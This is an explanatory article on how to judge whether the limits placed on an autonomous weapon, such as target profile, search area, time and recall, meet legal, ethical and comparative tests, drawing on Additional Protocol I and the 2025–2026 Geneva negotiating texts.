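# How to judge whether the limits on an autonomous weapon are adequate

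## Autonomous weapons and the limits placed on them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. Official texts often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Armed forces have had them for decades. Some ships carry guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, and even a landmine, which needs no computer, fits the definition. The user is the commander or operator who decides to activate the weapon and who answers for the attack. A limit is a restriction the user places on what the weapon may do alone. Limits set what kind of object it may strike, where and for how long it may search, and how many times it may fire. They can also set conditions for activating it or require that it stop on command.

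Governments have argued for more than a decade over which limits to require, mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026 it adopted by consensus a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument (the "2026 elements"). The treaty's member states then gave the experts two more years, as A News reported that November, and left open whether the result will be binding.

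### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition depends on what a weapon does, so it excludes a drone that a pilot steers onto its target by remote control, however advanced the electronics, and can include a weapon without any artificial intelligence. The US Defense Department's definition has the same core, as does the one agreed at the Geneva talks in 2026, which adds the condition that the engagement results in loss of life.

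Some governments and scholars have preferred a more demanding definition. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such definitions settle the debate in advance. If a weapon has to rewrite its own programming in the field to count as autonomous, no autonomous weapon could ever pass a legal review, because nobody could test it properly. They also criticize the broad definition because it covers both landmines and missile interceptors and, read strictly, excludes broken weapons. They fix the second problem by adding the words "if properly functioning".

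A broad definition of autonomous weapons does little harm to judgments about limits, because the limits have to suit the particular weapon anyway. The definition also should not exclude weapons with faults.

Systems that require human approval are harder to classify. A system that proposes a target and waits for a person's consent is not autonomous on this definition. But Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the person can end up merely rubber-stamping the machine's calculation. A system used that way is effectively an autonomous weapon. An "approve" button is therefore weak evidence of human control unless one also knows how long the operator has to decide and what the operator can see.

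### Why the user does not know what the weapon will hit

Someone firing an ordinary guided missile chooses the target, and the electronics only help the missile reach it. The user of an autonomous weapon instead chooses a target profile, a description of the sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The profile may include heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or the outline of an object in a camera image. The weapon waits or searches until something nearby produces those readings, and then it applies force. Because the surroundings trigger the strike, the user does not know the specific target, or the time and place of the strike, when activating the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues identify this as the core problem.

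A weapon's predictability, meaning how well the user can foresee its behaviour and its effects in the place and period of use, depends on the place as much as on the software. Under a simple rule such as "if a radar transmits on this frequency, dive at it", the same input always gives the same output, but the user still cannot tell which radar will transmit, when, or who will be standing beside it. Machine learning can add a further difficulty, because the user may be unable to foresee even the output.

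A false match is a person or object that fits the target profile but is not a lawful or intended target. For example, a civilian lorry may have much the same engine heat and outline as an army lorry. Much of the work of setting limits is making false matches rare or keeping them out of the weapon's reach.

### One use from start to finish

Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars on a plain ten kilometres by ten. The weapon is a small unmanned aircraft that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

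Some limits are set when the weapon is designed and built, before anyone plans how to use it. Designers choose the sensor, and engineers may or may not build in a self-destruct mechanism and a radio link. A user can narrow the target profile only as far as the sensor allows, and can recall the weapon only if it can receive the order.

In planning, the user loads the profile, draws the boundary of the search area and sets a search time of forty minutes. The user also adds a clinic on the northern edge to a no-strike list. Each aircraft carries one warhead, so the number launched caps the number of strikes. The user rules out a launch if the latest reconnaissance of the plain is more than fifteen minutes old.

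Activation is the decision that matters most in law. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires the user to assess each attack, meaning each act of violence against the adversary. An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target, and a single attack may contain several. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some date it from the moment the weapon detects or selects something. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not the sensor has found it. If they are right, the commander must be able, at launch, to answer for the whole forty minutes.

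The aircraft then flies a programmed route to the plain and switches on its sensor. A supervisor needs to watch it much more closely during the search than during the flight out. The boundary and time limit now apply, and a fail-safe mechanism may disable the aircraft if it exceeds either.

When a signal fits the profile, the aircraft dives. If no person is watching, only the profile and the no-strike list can keep it from striking the wrong target. The size of the warhead determines how far the harm spreads. The dive is the last chance for recall, which means stopping, redirecting or disabling the weapon after activation and before it causes harm. On some weapons of this type, the operator can still abort until a few seconds before impact, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI survey (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017).

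If no radar transmits within forty minutes, the aircraft destroys itself or, on some models, flies home. Afterwards the user's staff compare what it hit with what they expected and may tighten the limits for the next launch.

### Three real types

The Phalanx, an American gun system that defends ships at close range, has tightly limited autonomy. Its radar tracks an object while its computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. The gun engages only objects that pass all three checks. The crew can adjust the speed range, and an operator supervises the system and can abort an engagement. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Centurion, a related system used on land, can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the Phalanx can also fire on fast attack boats. They attribute the difference mainly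 to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land.

The invented aircraft over the plain resembles the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. The Harpy flies to a preset area, turns on a seeker that homes on radar signals, and attacks without further instruction. A later version, the Harpy NG, can stay up for nine hours and move on to secondary targets if it does not find the preferred ones. In a 2017 count that is now out of date, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering munitions in service that could complete the whole sequence alone. All four were Israeli, and three also offered a mode in which a person kept control.

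The war in Ukraine has since produced a third type, a drone that finds its own target after it loses its radio link. It is easily confused with a drone that has "target lock", which El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* described in August 2026. With target lock, a pilot sees and marks the target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds if jamming cuts the signal. Because a person has chosen the target, that drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. With the third type, according to an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the operator guides the drone to the area, contact breaks, and the drone then searches for and identifies a target itself. The same expert doubts that operators will disappear soon. He warns that over a flight of 200 kilometres, a system error could make the drone a danger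 to friendly troops or civilians.

How often drones take that further step in combat is hard to establish. A Ukrainian analyst cited in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* says that every system now on the battlefield keeps people substantially involved. Yet the same article gives Ukraine's own account of its June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, in which some drones lost their signal, continued along the planned route, and had warheads that activated automatically on detecting targets. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered a computing module with readable object-recognition software from the wreckage. The software is good evidence of what the drone could do but weaker evidence that nobody picked the target on that occasion, and the investigators belong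 to one of the warring parties. Tests give clearer evidence because the people running them know what the operator did. In a test described by Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

### Three groups of controls

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available controls by what each control acts on. This grouping has the advantage of not depending on any particular technology.

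Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict the machine itself. They determine which types of target it can attack, how narrowly the target profile is defined, where and for how long it can operate, and how powerful its warhead is. They also include fail-safe mechanisms. Designers build some of these controls in, and users set the rest before launch.

Controls on the environment change or select the surroundings in which the weapon is used. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn off civilian ships. An army can put up fences and signs, or use the weapon only where no civilians are present. These measures need upkeep for as long as the weapon is active, and they can fail badly. Nobody can supervise a landmine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. These did not protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

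Under human supervision, a person watches the weapon and can veto its actions or shut it down. This requires a working communications link, enough time to intervene, and an operator who is still paying attention. People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom errs, and an enemy can jam the link.

According to the study, most uses will probably need all three groups together, with more weight on one where another is weak. Real weapons support this. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has little time to judge each shot, so the Phalanx depends more on its narrow checks and on the relative emptiness of the sea. The drone that keeps hunting for targets after losing its link is a starker case. Its builders designed it to keep operating when supervision ends, and from then on its safety depends entirely on what the operator programmed beforehand and on who happens to be in the area.

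### A limit and the criterion for judging it

Anyone with a clock can check whether a weapon kept to a limit of forty minutes, but judging whether that limit was acceptable requires a criterion, such as "short enough that the user's information stays valid". Boulanin and colleagues explain the reason for this criterion. The user launches the weapon on assumptions about the target and its surroundings, and the lawfulness of the attack depends on those assumptions continuing to hold. A warship remains a military target all afternoon, but a house full of soldiers may stop being one as soon as they leave.

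In the invented case, the commander last looked at the plain fifteen minutes before launch, and the flight out takes ten. By the end of a forty-minute search, the information is sixty-five minutes old. If civilians from the nearest village could reach the radar sites within half an hour of that last look, the forty-minute limit is inadequate, and the search could last at most five minutes. The same limit would be adequate over a stretch of sea that no civilian vessel could reach in two hours. A live video feed also changes the calculation if an operator is actually watching it, because it keeps the information up to date.

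A limit that is adequate in one place can be reckless in another, and different limits can meet the same criterion. When SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, no single combination of controls suited them all. Rule-makers face a trade-off between fixed numbers, which are easy to verify but crude, and criteria, which can be applied to different weapons but leave users room to judge in their own favour.

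### The order of an assessment

An assessor, who may be a military lawyer, a commander or an outside analyst, first establishes what the limits have to achieve and for whom, because without those criteria there is no way to judge the numbers. The assessor then checks the written rules, since a prohibition can end the inquiry before anyone calculates anything. The next step is to assess how predictable the weapon is. If nobody can say how it behaves, a boundary or a time limit may still contain the damage, but the user cannot claim to know what will happen within those limits.

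The assessor can then examine the limits themselves, starting with the target profile, because it determines which objects the weapon could mistake for targets. The area determines how many of those objects are within reach and how quickly their number can change. That rate of change determines how long the weapon may operate and how many engagements it may carry out. The assessor next checks whether recall would still work under jamming, since recall is the safeguard for situations the earlier limits were not designed for. Finally, the assessor judges all the limits together, because a weakness in one may be tolerable if another makes up for it.

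## What a limit has to achieve

People who argue over whether a limit on an autonomous weapon is adequate often disagree about what the limit is for. A military lawyer will want the user to be able to foresee and limit the effects of a particular attack. Someone with moral concerns may care more about whether a person decided to use force and can answer for it. A defence planner may ask only whether the weapon does less harm than soldiers or other weapons would.

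### The legal test

The legal test comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or if it uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

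Article 51(5) adds two examples. An attacker may not bombard a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker also may not go ahead when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and not attack if the expected harm would be excessive. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so it matters whether the weapon can be recalled.

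These articles were written for weapons in general, but they imply a test for autonomous weapons. A user cannot direct a weapon at a specific objective without knowing what it is likely to strike in the place where it will operate, or weigh expected harm without some basis for estimating it. The user must therefore be able to foresee the weapon's effects. The user also needs a way to limit those effects, because a user who foresees that the weapon may hit a school bus and cannot prevent it must not launch. Restrictions on target, area and time are among the available means.

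The ICRC's delegate described the test in much the same way during the 2026 Geneva talks, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate argued that existing law requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. On this view, a weapon that nobody can steer after launch may still pass if the user has confined it well enough beforehand. Governments at the talks then negotiated wording for the test.

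*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) similarly concludes that people must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, and adds that it must be possible to trace those effects back to the people involved. It also concludes that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

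Singapore's delegate pointed out in Geneva that the legal standard is forward-looking from the time of the decision and does not require perfect prediction. Austria, when it joined the Protocol, declared that the information actually available to the commander at that time is decisive. The outcome of an attack therefore does not prove whether the limits were adequate. A commander who launches without checking for civilians, and by luck hits only radars, has still failed to meet the standard. Ignorance is no defence if the commander could feasibly have checked, although governments still disagree about how much "everything feasible" covers.

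The treaty is less clear about how tight the limits must be. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an entry in its database of customary law, says that the ban on effects that cannot be limited "begs the question" of what the limits are. State practice points to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space, and the entry gives biological weapons as its example. The effects of a drone with two hours of battery life are much easier to contain. On its own, this part of Article 51 probably rules out only extreme cases, and most judgments about a boundary or a time limit will depend on proportionality and precautions.

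### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The Dutch government's treaty register for the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that Russia, Ukraine and China are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Türkiye and Azerbaijan are not listed as parties. This matters here because the Harpy is Israeli and the Phalanx is American.

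The rule still binds those states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and applies whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC concludes that the definition of indiscriminate attacks is customary in both wars between states and civil wars, and cites American and Indian practice among its evidence. It found no official practice to the contrary. Even France, which cast the only vote against Article 51 at the drafting conference, later joined the Protocol without a reservation to that article.

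The evidence is weaker for the part of the definition of indiscriminate attacks that is most relevant to limits, which covers effects that nobody can limit. The CCW's protocols on mines and booby-traps repeat the definition but omit that part, so for a state outside Additional Protocol I it rests mainly on custom. An assessor dealing with such a state does better to rely on the duty to direct each attack at a specific objective, which has firmer support.

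### Must a person make the judgment?

Governments also disagree about whether a machine may do some of the evaluating that Articles 51 and 57 require. One of the two camps that Boulanin and colleagues describe holds that the law is concerned with effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the expected results are lawful. On this view, engineers could turn parts of the legal assessment into indicators, such as a target profile or a threshold for threat level, wherever the setting is simple enough. Less human supervision would be needed as technology improved.

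The other camp holds that the rules require human judgment whatever the technology can do. Proportionality is their best example. No common unit exists for comparing a destroyed bridge with injured civilians, and the value of the bridge changes with the battle. If the enemy offers a ceasefire at noon, a weapon released that morning to hit fuel lorries cannot detect the offer.

The disagreement matters less for judging limits than it first appears to, because both camps expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could produce unlawful effects. The 2019 guiding principles of the Geneva talks also state that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. They leave open how far people may rely on machines in making those decisions, but under either reading a user who cannot foresee the effects has failed.

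### What counts as one attack

The duties in Articles 51 and 57 apply mostly to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, without limiting how long it can last or how large an area it can cover. This seldom matters with a rifle, but when a weapon can search for days, it can determine whether the user's assessment covers anything the weapon does.

A week contains 252 forty-minute searches. If each search counts as an attack, someone has to make 252 assessments, each with recent information. If the whole week counts as one attack, someone makes a single assessment on Monday morning, when nobody can know what will be parked beside a target on Saturday.

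A larger attack also changes the proportionality assessment. Suppose a weapon patrols a supply route for a week, and its user expects it to destroy twenty army lorries, nineteen on open road and one in a market, where the strike would kill eight civilians. Killing eight civilians to destroy one lorry is very likely excessive. If the whole week counts as one attack, the eight deaths are weighed against all twenty lorries, and a lawyer might accept them even though the strike in the market is the same.

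Several engagements can legitimately be counted as one attack. When Australia ratified the Protocol, it declared that it measures military advantage from the attack "considered as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. It is sensible to treat a raid by six aircraft on one airfield as a single attack. If every engagement were a separate attack and each needed a fresh human assessment, the Phalanx could not lawfully defend a ship against a salvo of missiles.

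The ban on treating separate objectives in a town as one partly limits this, but Boulanin and colleagues find that its meaning for autonomous weapons is unsettled. It might prevent a user from sending one weapon after several distinct targets without new authorization, or it might allow this when the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective, such as an air-defence network.

There is disagreement over when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. A 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC puts the start at activation, and the law on landmines supports that view. Under the amended CCW protocol on mines, "any placement" of a mine counts as use, and activating an autonomous weapon is the nearest equivalent to placing a mine. A weapon switched on far from its search area may be an exception, since it threatens nobody until it arrives.

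The United States argued in 2019 that the legal requirements address attacks, and not the firing or activation of a weapon as such. One firing might be only part of an attack, and activation might not be an attack at all. The argument has some merit, because a warship's crew may switch on a defensive gun hours before any missile appears. But if the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, it may begin when no person is deciding anything. The American position is therefore defensible only if the people who planned the mission must still make the full assessment. Article 57 supports that condition, because it applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and it requires constant care throughout military operations.

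An attack could end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching. If the user changes the target profile halfway through, lawyers could call the result a new attack or the resumption of a suspended one. This matters because a new attack presumably requires new assessments and a resumed one may not.

Until governments agree on an answer, a cautious assessor can count as one attack only as much of the mission as the user could really assess at launch. This rule is slightly circular, because it uses the quality of the assessment to decide what the assessment must cover, but its errors tend to favour civilians. It also helps to calculate proportionality twice, once for the whole mission and once for each part that the user can foresee separately. If the expected harm is proportionate only for the whole mission, as in the market example, the favourable result comes from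 counting the whole mission as one attack.

### The ethical test: responsibility

The ethical test is whether a person made the decision to use force and can answer for it. Pressing a button is not enough to meet this test. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who must press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

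One proposal sets three requirements for meaningful control. First, the operator must make an informed and conscious decision. Second, the operator must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the action is lawful. Third, designers must build and test the weapon, and instructors must train the operator, so that control works in practice. Tight limits help with the second requirement because they reduce what the operator has to know. For example, an officer can learn much more about what a weapon will encounter in four square kilometres over the next half hour than in a whole province over the next month.

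The main worry behind the test is an accountability gap. A weapon may pass every check, including the reviews that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons, and then strike a wrong target that its user did not choose. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, only natural persons can be guilty of a crime, so the weapon cannot be. A conviction also ordinarily requires knowledge and intent, so an officer who did not foresee the strike may have committed no war crime either.

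Horowitz and Scharre give the example of American Patriot air-defence systems that mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft early in the Iraq War of 2003, killing the pilots. The case also shows how the ethical test differs from the legal one. The rules on indiscriminate attacks and precautions protect civilians, so they offer little help in deciding who should answer for the deaths of friendly pilots.

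One reply to this worry is that people already share responsibility in ordinary military operations. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorized the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire. Each of these is a meaningful decision. Boulanin and colleagues report that some governments and scholars accept shared responsibility for autonomous weapons, provided it is clear who in the chain of command decides what. Critics answer that sharing responsibility leaves nobody fully responsible, and that engineers and technicians lengthen the chain. Others want one commander to be responsible for activating the weapon and for everything that follows.

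Naming one commander formally settles who is accountable for an autonomous weapon. This is fair to the commander, and useful to victims, only if the commander could have known what the weapon would do. A lieutenant who is made answerable for a weapon's week-long search of a city can be blamed for what it does but does not control it.

The demand for control can also go too far. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts campaigning on the issue, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change, and have a means of rapidly stopping every attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that this would outlaw weapons as old as the sling, since no one can stop a stone after releasing it. They prefer the standard of "adequate" information proposed by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the rule on weapon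 reviews. Their objection succeeds against a demand for perfect awareness, but it is weaker as a defence of autonomous weapons in general, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a stone, can search for a target for hours after launch.

### The ethical test: dignity

The dignity argument would apply even if every strike were lawful and an officer were accountable for each one. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that respect for human dignity forbids leaving life-or-death decisions about people to machines. They draw the principle from human rights law and the first article of Germany's constitution. The reasoning is that anyone who kills should at least recognize the victim as a human being, which a machine matching sensor readings to a profile cannot do.

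Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, makes a legal version of the argument. It relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in Additional Protocol I and older treaties that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". As Boulanin and colleagues summarize the argument, the principles of humanity require compassion and ethical judgment, which machines lack, and autonomous weapons conflict with the dictates of public conscience because governments, experts and members of the public have expressed moral discomfort with them.

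The critics reply that a weapon without emotions also has no fear or desire for revenge, and that if it strikes more accurately, using it may be more humane. They add that surveys of public conscience are not unanimous, and that nobody has established whose conscience counts or how to measure it without bias. Existing weapons may not respect dignity any better, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not see the people it kills.

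The artillery comparison weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, but it does not show that they are acceptable. Both kinds of weapon could be objectionable, and the gunners at least decided to fire at that place and time. The survey evidence is weak support for either side. People disagree morally about whether it matters in itself that a person chooses each death, and better sensors will not resolve that disagreement.

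Dignity and responsibility therefore call for different limits. Shortening the weapon's search from a week to an hour makes it easier for a commander to answer for the result, but it doesn't meet the dignity objection, because a machine still picks out the person to be killed. Restricting its targets to missiles, radars or unoccupied vehicles does much more to meet that objection. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want a ban on fully autonomous weapons, with a human approving every target, but would let Germany keep its defensive systems that react to military objects, under strict constraints.

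### The comparative test

Under the comparative test, limits are adequate if the weapon, used within them, does less harm than soldiers or other weapons would. Russia made this case in Geneva, in a 2020 paper quoted by Boulanin and colleagues. It argued that autonomous weapons are accurate and fast, and that they remove errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. It claimed this would reduce unintended attacks on civilians. Boulanin and colleagues also cite papers by Israel and the United States for the view that the net humanitarian effect is what counts.

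The argument is strongest for defence against missiles and rockets, where a crew has too little time to judge each shot. By 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre, at least thirty countries had human-supervised defensive systems of this kind, and their use had raised few legal questions. A rule that forced a ship's crew to aim by hand might cause deaths without preventing any. Russia's broader claim about civilians plausibly explains why machines might err less often, but it doesn't provide a measured error rate, which an army would need for the particular weapon and place.

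The comparison has some legal standing because Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. But a favourable comparison cannot replace the legal test. If an artillery barrage would kill thirty civilians for a trivial gain, a drone that would kill ten for the same gain may also be unlawful.

Choosing the comparison is the difficult part. The relevant alternative is what the army would actually do in the same place without the weapon, which sometimes means not attacking. Supporters may instead compare the weapon with exhausted conscripts or unguided shells, and opponents may compare it with a careful pilot who has a live video feed. It also helps to compare the weapon with the same drone and camera when a person approves each strike. Otherwise, evaluators may attribute to autonomy an improvement that came from the camera.

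Whether an autonomous weapon compares well with soldiers also depends on whether errors are counted per strike or in total. Suppose soldiers hit the wrong target in 5 per cent of strikes and the weapon does so in 2 per cent. If the weapon is so cheap and safe for the attacker that the army carries out 300 strikes with it where soldiers would have made 40, the expected number of wrong targets rises from two to six. Averages can also obscure rare disasters. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a faulty autonomous weapon could engage many wrong targets, whereas one confused soldier usually does less damage before somebody intervenes.

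People also disagree about whose harm to count. Australia's declaration counts the security of the attacking forces as part of military advantage, so the law may recognize a benefit in a weapon that spares the attacker's own troops. But assessors should keep the numbers of soldiers saved and civilians killed separate, because subtracting one from the other can favor a weapon that shifts risk from soldiers to civilians.

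### One gun, two time limits

Suppose two armies face each other across a strip of farmland. Everyone has left the strip, and the defenders have fenced it off. A village stands 300 metres away across a river, but the walk from there to the strip by way of a bridge is four kilometres, or 48 minutes at five kilometres an hour. The defenders expect an assault on foot. They have an autonomous gun that fires at any upright, moving person in the strip. Assume, generously, that tests have shown it reliably holds fire when someone lies down or raises both hands.

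The commander activates the gun for 30 minutes, five minutes after a patrol has confirmed that the strip is empty. The patrol's information will be at most 35 minutes old, so no villager can have arrived on foot. On these facts the limits pass the legal test. They also meet the responsibility argument, because the commander knows who can be in the strip, understands the gun and can answer for the decision. The dignity argument is still a reason to object, because the gun selects individual people to kill. The result of the comparative test depends on the alternative. The staff expect stray mortar shells to kill three villagers and the gun to kill none. A remotely operated gun with the same camera would also kill no villagers, and its operator might recognize an attempt to surrender that the software does not.

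If the commander leaves the gun on for a week without further patrols, the staff expect two villagers to wander into the strip and be shot. Mortars, fired only during assaults, would kill six over the same week. The gun would still kill fewer people, but it now fails the legal test because the commander cannot direct the attack at a military objective. On Monday, the commander has no basis for saying who will be in the strip on Thursday, and the gun would be aiming at the two villagers. The deaths from stray mortar shells would be incidental to an attack on soldiers, so a lawyer would weigh them under proportionality.

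The commander could instead renew the thirty-minute limit after each new patrol. That would restore the result under the legal test and keep expected civilian deaths near zero, but patrols would have to go out all week. It would not answer the dignity objection, which is about what the gun is allowed to shoot at and would be just as strong if the limit were thirty seconds.

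## What governments and the Red Cross have written down

No treaty sets a maximum search time or a maximum area for an autonomous weapon. An assessor who wants something more specific than the general rules of Additional Protocol I has to turn to documents with less legal force. Several of these list much the same limits but differ in who has to follow them. The ICRC's recommendations and the 2026 elements from the Geneva talks bind nobody, although some of the elements restate law that already binds states. A national rule such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 binds that department's own staff until the department changes it.

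### What the Red Cross recommends

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that the constraints on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and against what, are loosening. It added that swarms and AI in targeting could further erode the limits in existing law.

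A weapon that falls under either ban would remain banned even if its use were limited in area or time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers draft wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase very close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. It would also cover any weapon with a target profile that represents people in some other way.

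Under this wording, the autonomous gun guarding the fenced strip of farmland would be illegal even with a thirty-minute limit and a fresh patrol report, because it fires at human figures. A Phalanx firing at missiles would remain legal. A weapon that targets tanks would apparently also remain legal, because its target profile represents a vehicle, so the ban would still allow machines to kill the crew inside.

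The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, because these are less likely to be in civilian use by the time of the strike than something like a requisitioned bus. It also regards the limits that governments were drafting in Geneva as a minimum.

States have given the ICRC a recognized role in promoting and developing IHL, so its recommendations carry some authority, but a weapon can breach them and still be lawful. The recommendations are most useful as a strict benchmark, provided the assessor doesn't present them as the law.

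### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. Its third part, Box III, contains the provisions on limits.

Paragraph 2 of Box III bans the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This legal test refers to the circumstances of use, so the same drone could be allowed over empty sea and banned over a town. Because the test also refers to IHL, a government can argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

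Paragraph 7 is more practical. It lists five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. Under measure A, the weapon operates within a responsible chain of command, a human assesses the legal obligations, and those involved give due regard to ethical considerations. Under measure B, the people responsible must be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

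Measure C prevents the weapon from making significant changes to its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission. The other limits depend on this one, because a forty-minute limit on a search has no effect if the software can extend it by itself. Measure D is timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism, or both. Measure E restricts the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians.

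Measure B requires that the commander be able to adequately anticipate the weapon's effects. An assessor needs this criterion but could easily miss it among the restrictions that the measure lists. The forty-minute search for radars on the plain has all of those restrictions. But if villagers can reach the radar sites before the search ends, the commander cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the final minutes, and the mission fails measure B. An assessor who only checks whether each limit exists would wrongly pass it.

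The December draft was never binding. According to its opening lines, nothing in it had reached consensus until everything had. It is still useful as a checklist because it is detailed and shows which limits governments were prepared to discuss before the final bargaining.

### How the text changed in 2026

The measures appear under a different paragraph number in almost every version, so a reference to "paragraph 36" or "paragraph 37" is unreliable unless it also includes the version.

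| Version | Where the measures stood | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraph 7 | Five measures, including the number of engagements and the restriction to military objects |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36(a)–(d) | Restriction to military objects gone; a requirement of predictability stood in paragraph 39(c) |
| Chair's suggestions during the final session | Paragraph 38 | Number of engagements gone |
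| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Paragraph 37 | Paragraph on manufacture and transfer gone |
| Text on the last evening, 4 September 2026 | Paragraph 36, judging by a Turkish statement | Legal reviews now stood in paragraph 37 |

The July draft was more demanding than the December text in one respect. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required the operation of an autonomous weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC saw this requirement, together with the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, as a way to put the law on indiscriminate attacks into practice. It called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but objected that governments had dropped the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

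According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained the revised draft of 3 September to delegates that morning. He had deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He had found no acceptable verb for it, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted the draft as a basis for further work.

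The chair had kept the paragraph on predictability at that stage. Some delegations had objected that its terms were not agreed in IHL, and he tried to address this by explaining in the text what each term required.

### What the governments adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in the Express Tribune, put the number of countries at 128 and noted that the text was not yet public. The document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Anyone who cites the elements should take the wording and paragraph numbers from that document, not from a draft.

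The adopted report keeps the limits on the types of targets, the duration and the area, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In the article's summary, states are to use the weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the scale of the operation appropriately, and make it possible, as far as is feasible, to stop or disable the weapons. The report also calls for measures against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily. A news summary is good evidence that these limits are in the report, but weaker evidence on whether states "must", "should" or "can" apply them, which was the main dispute.

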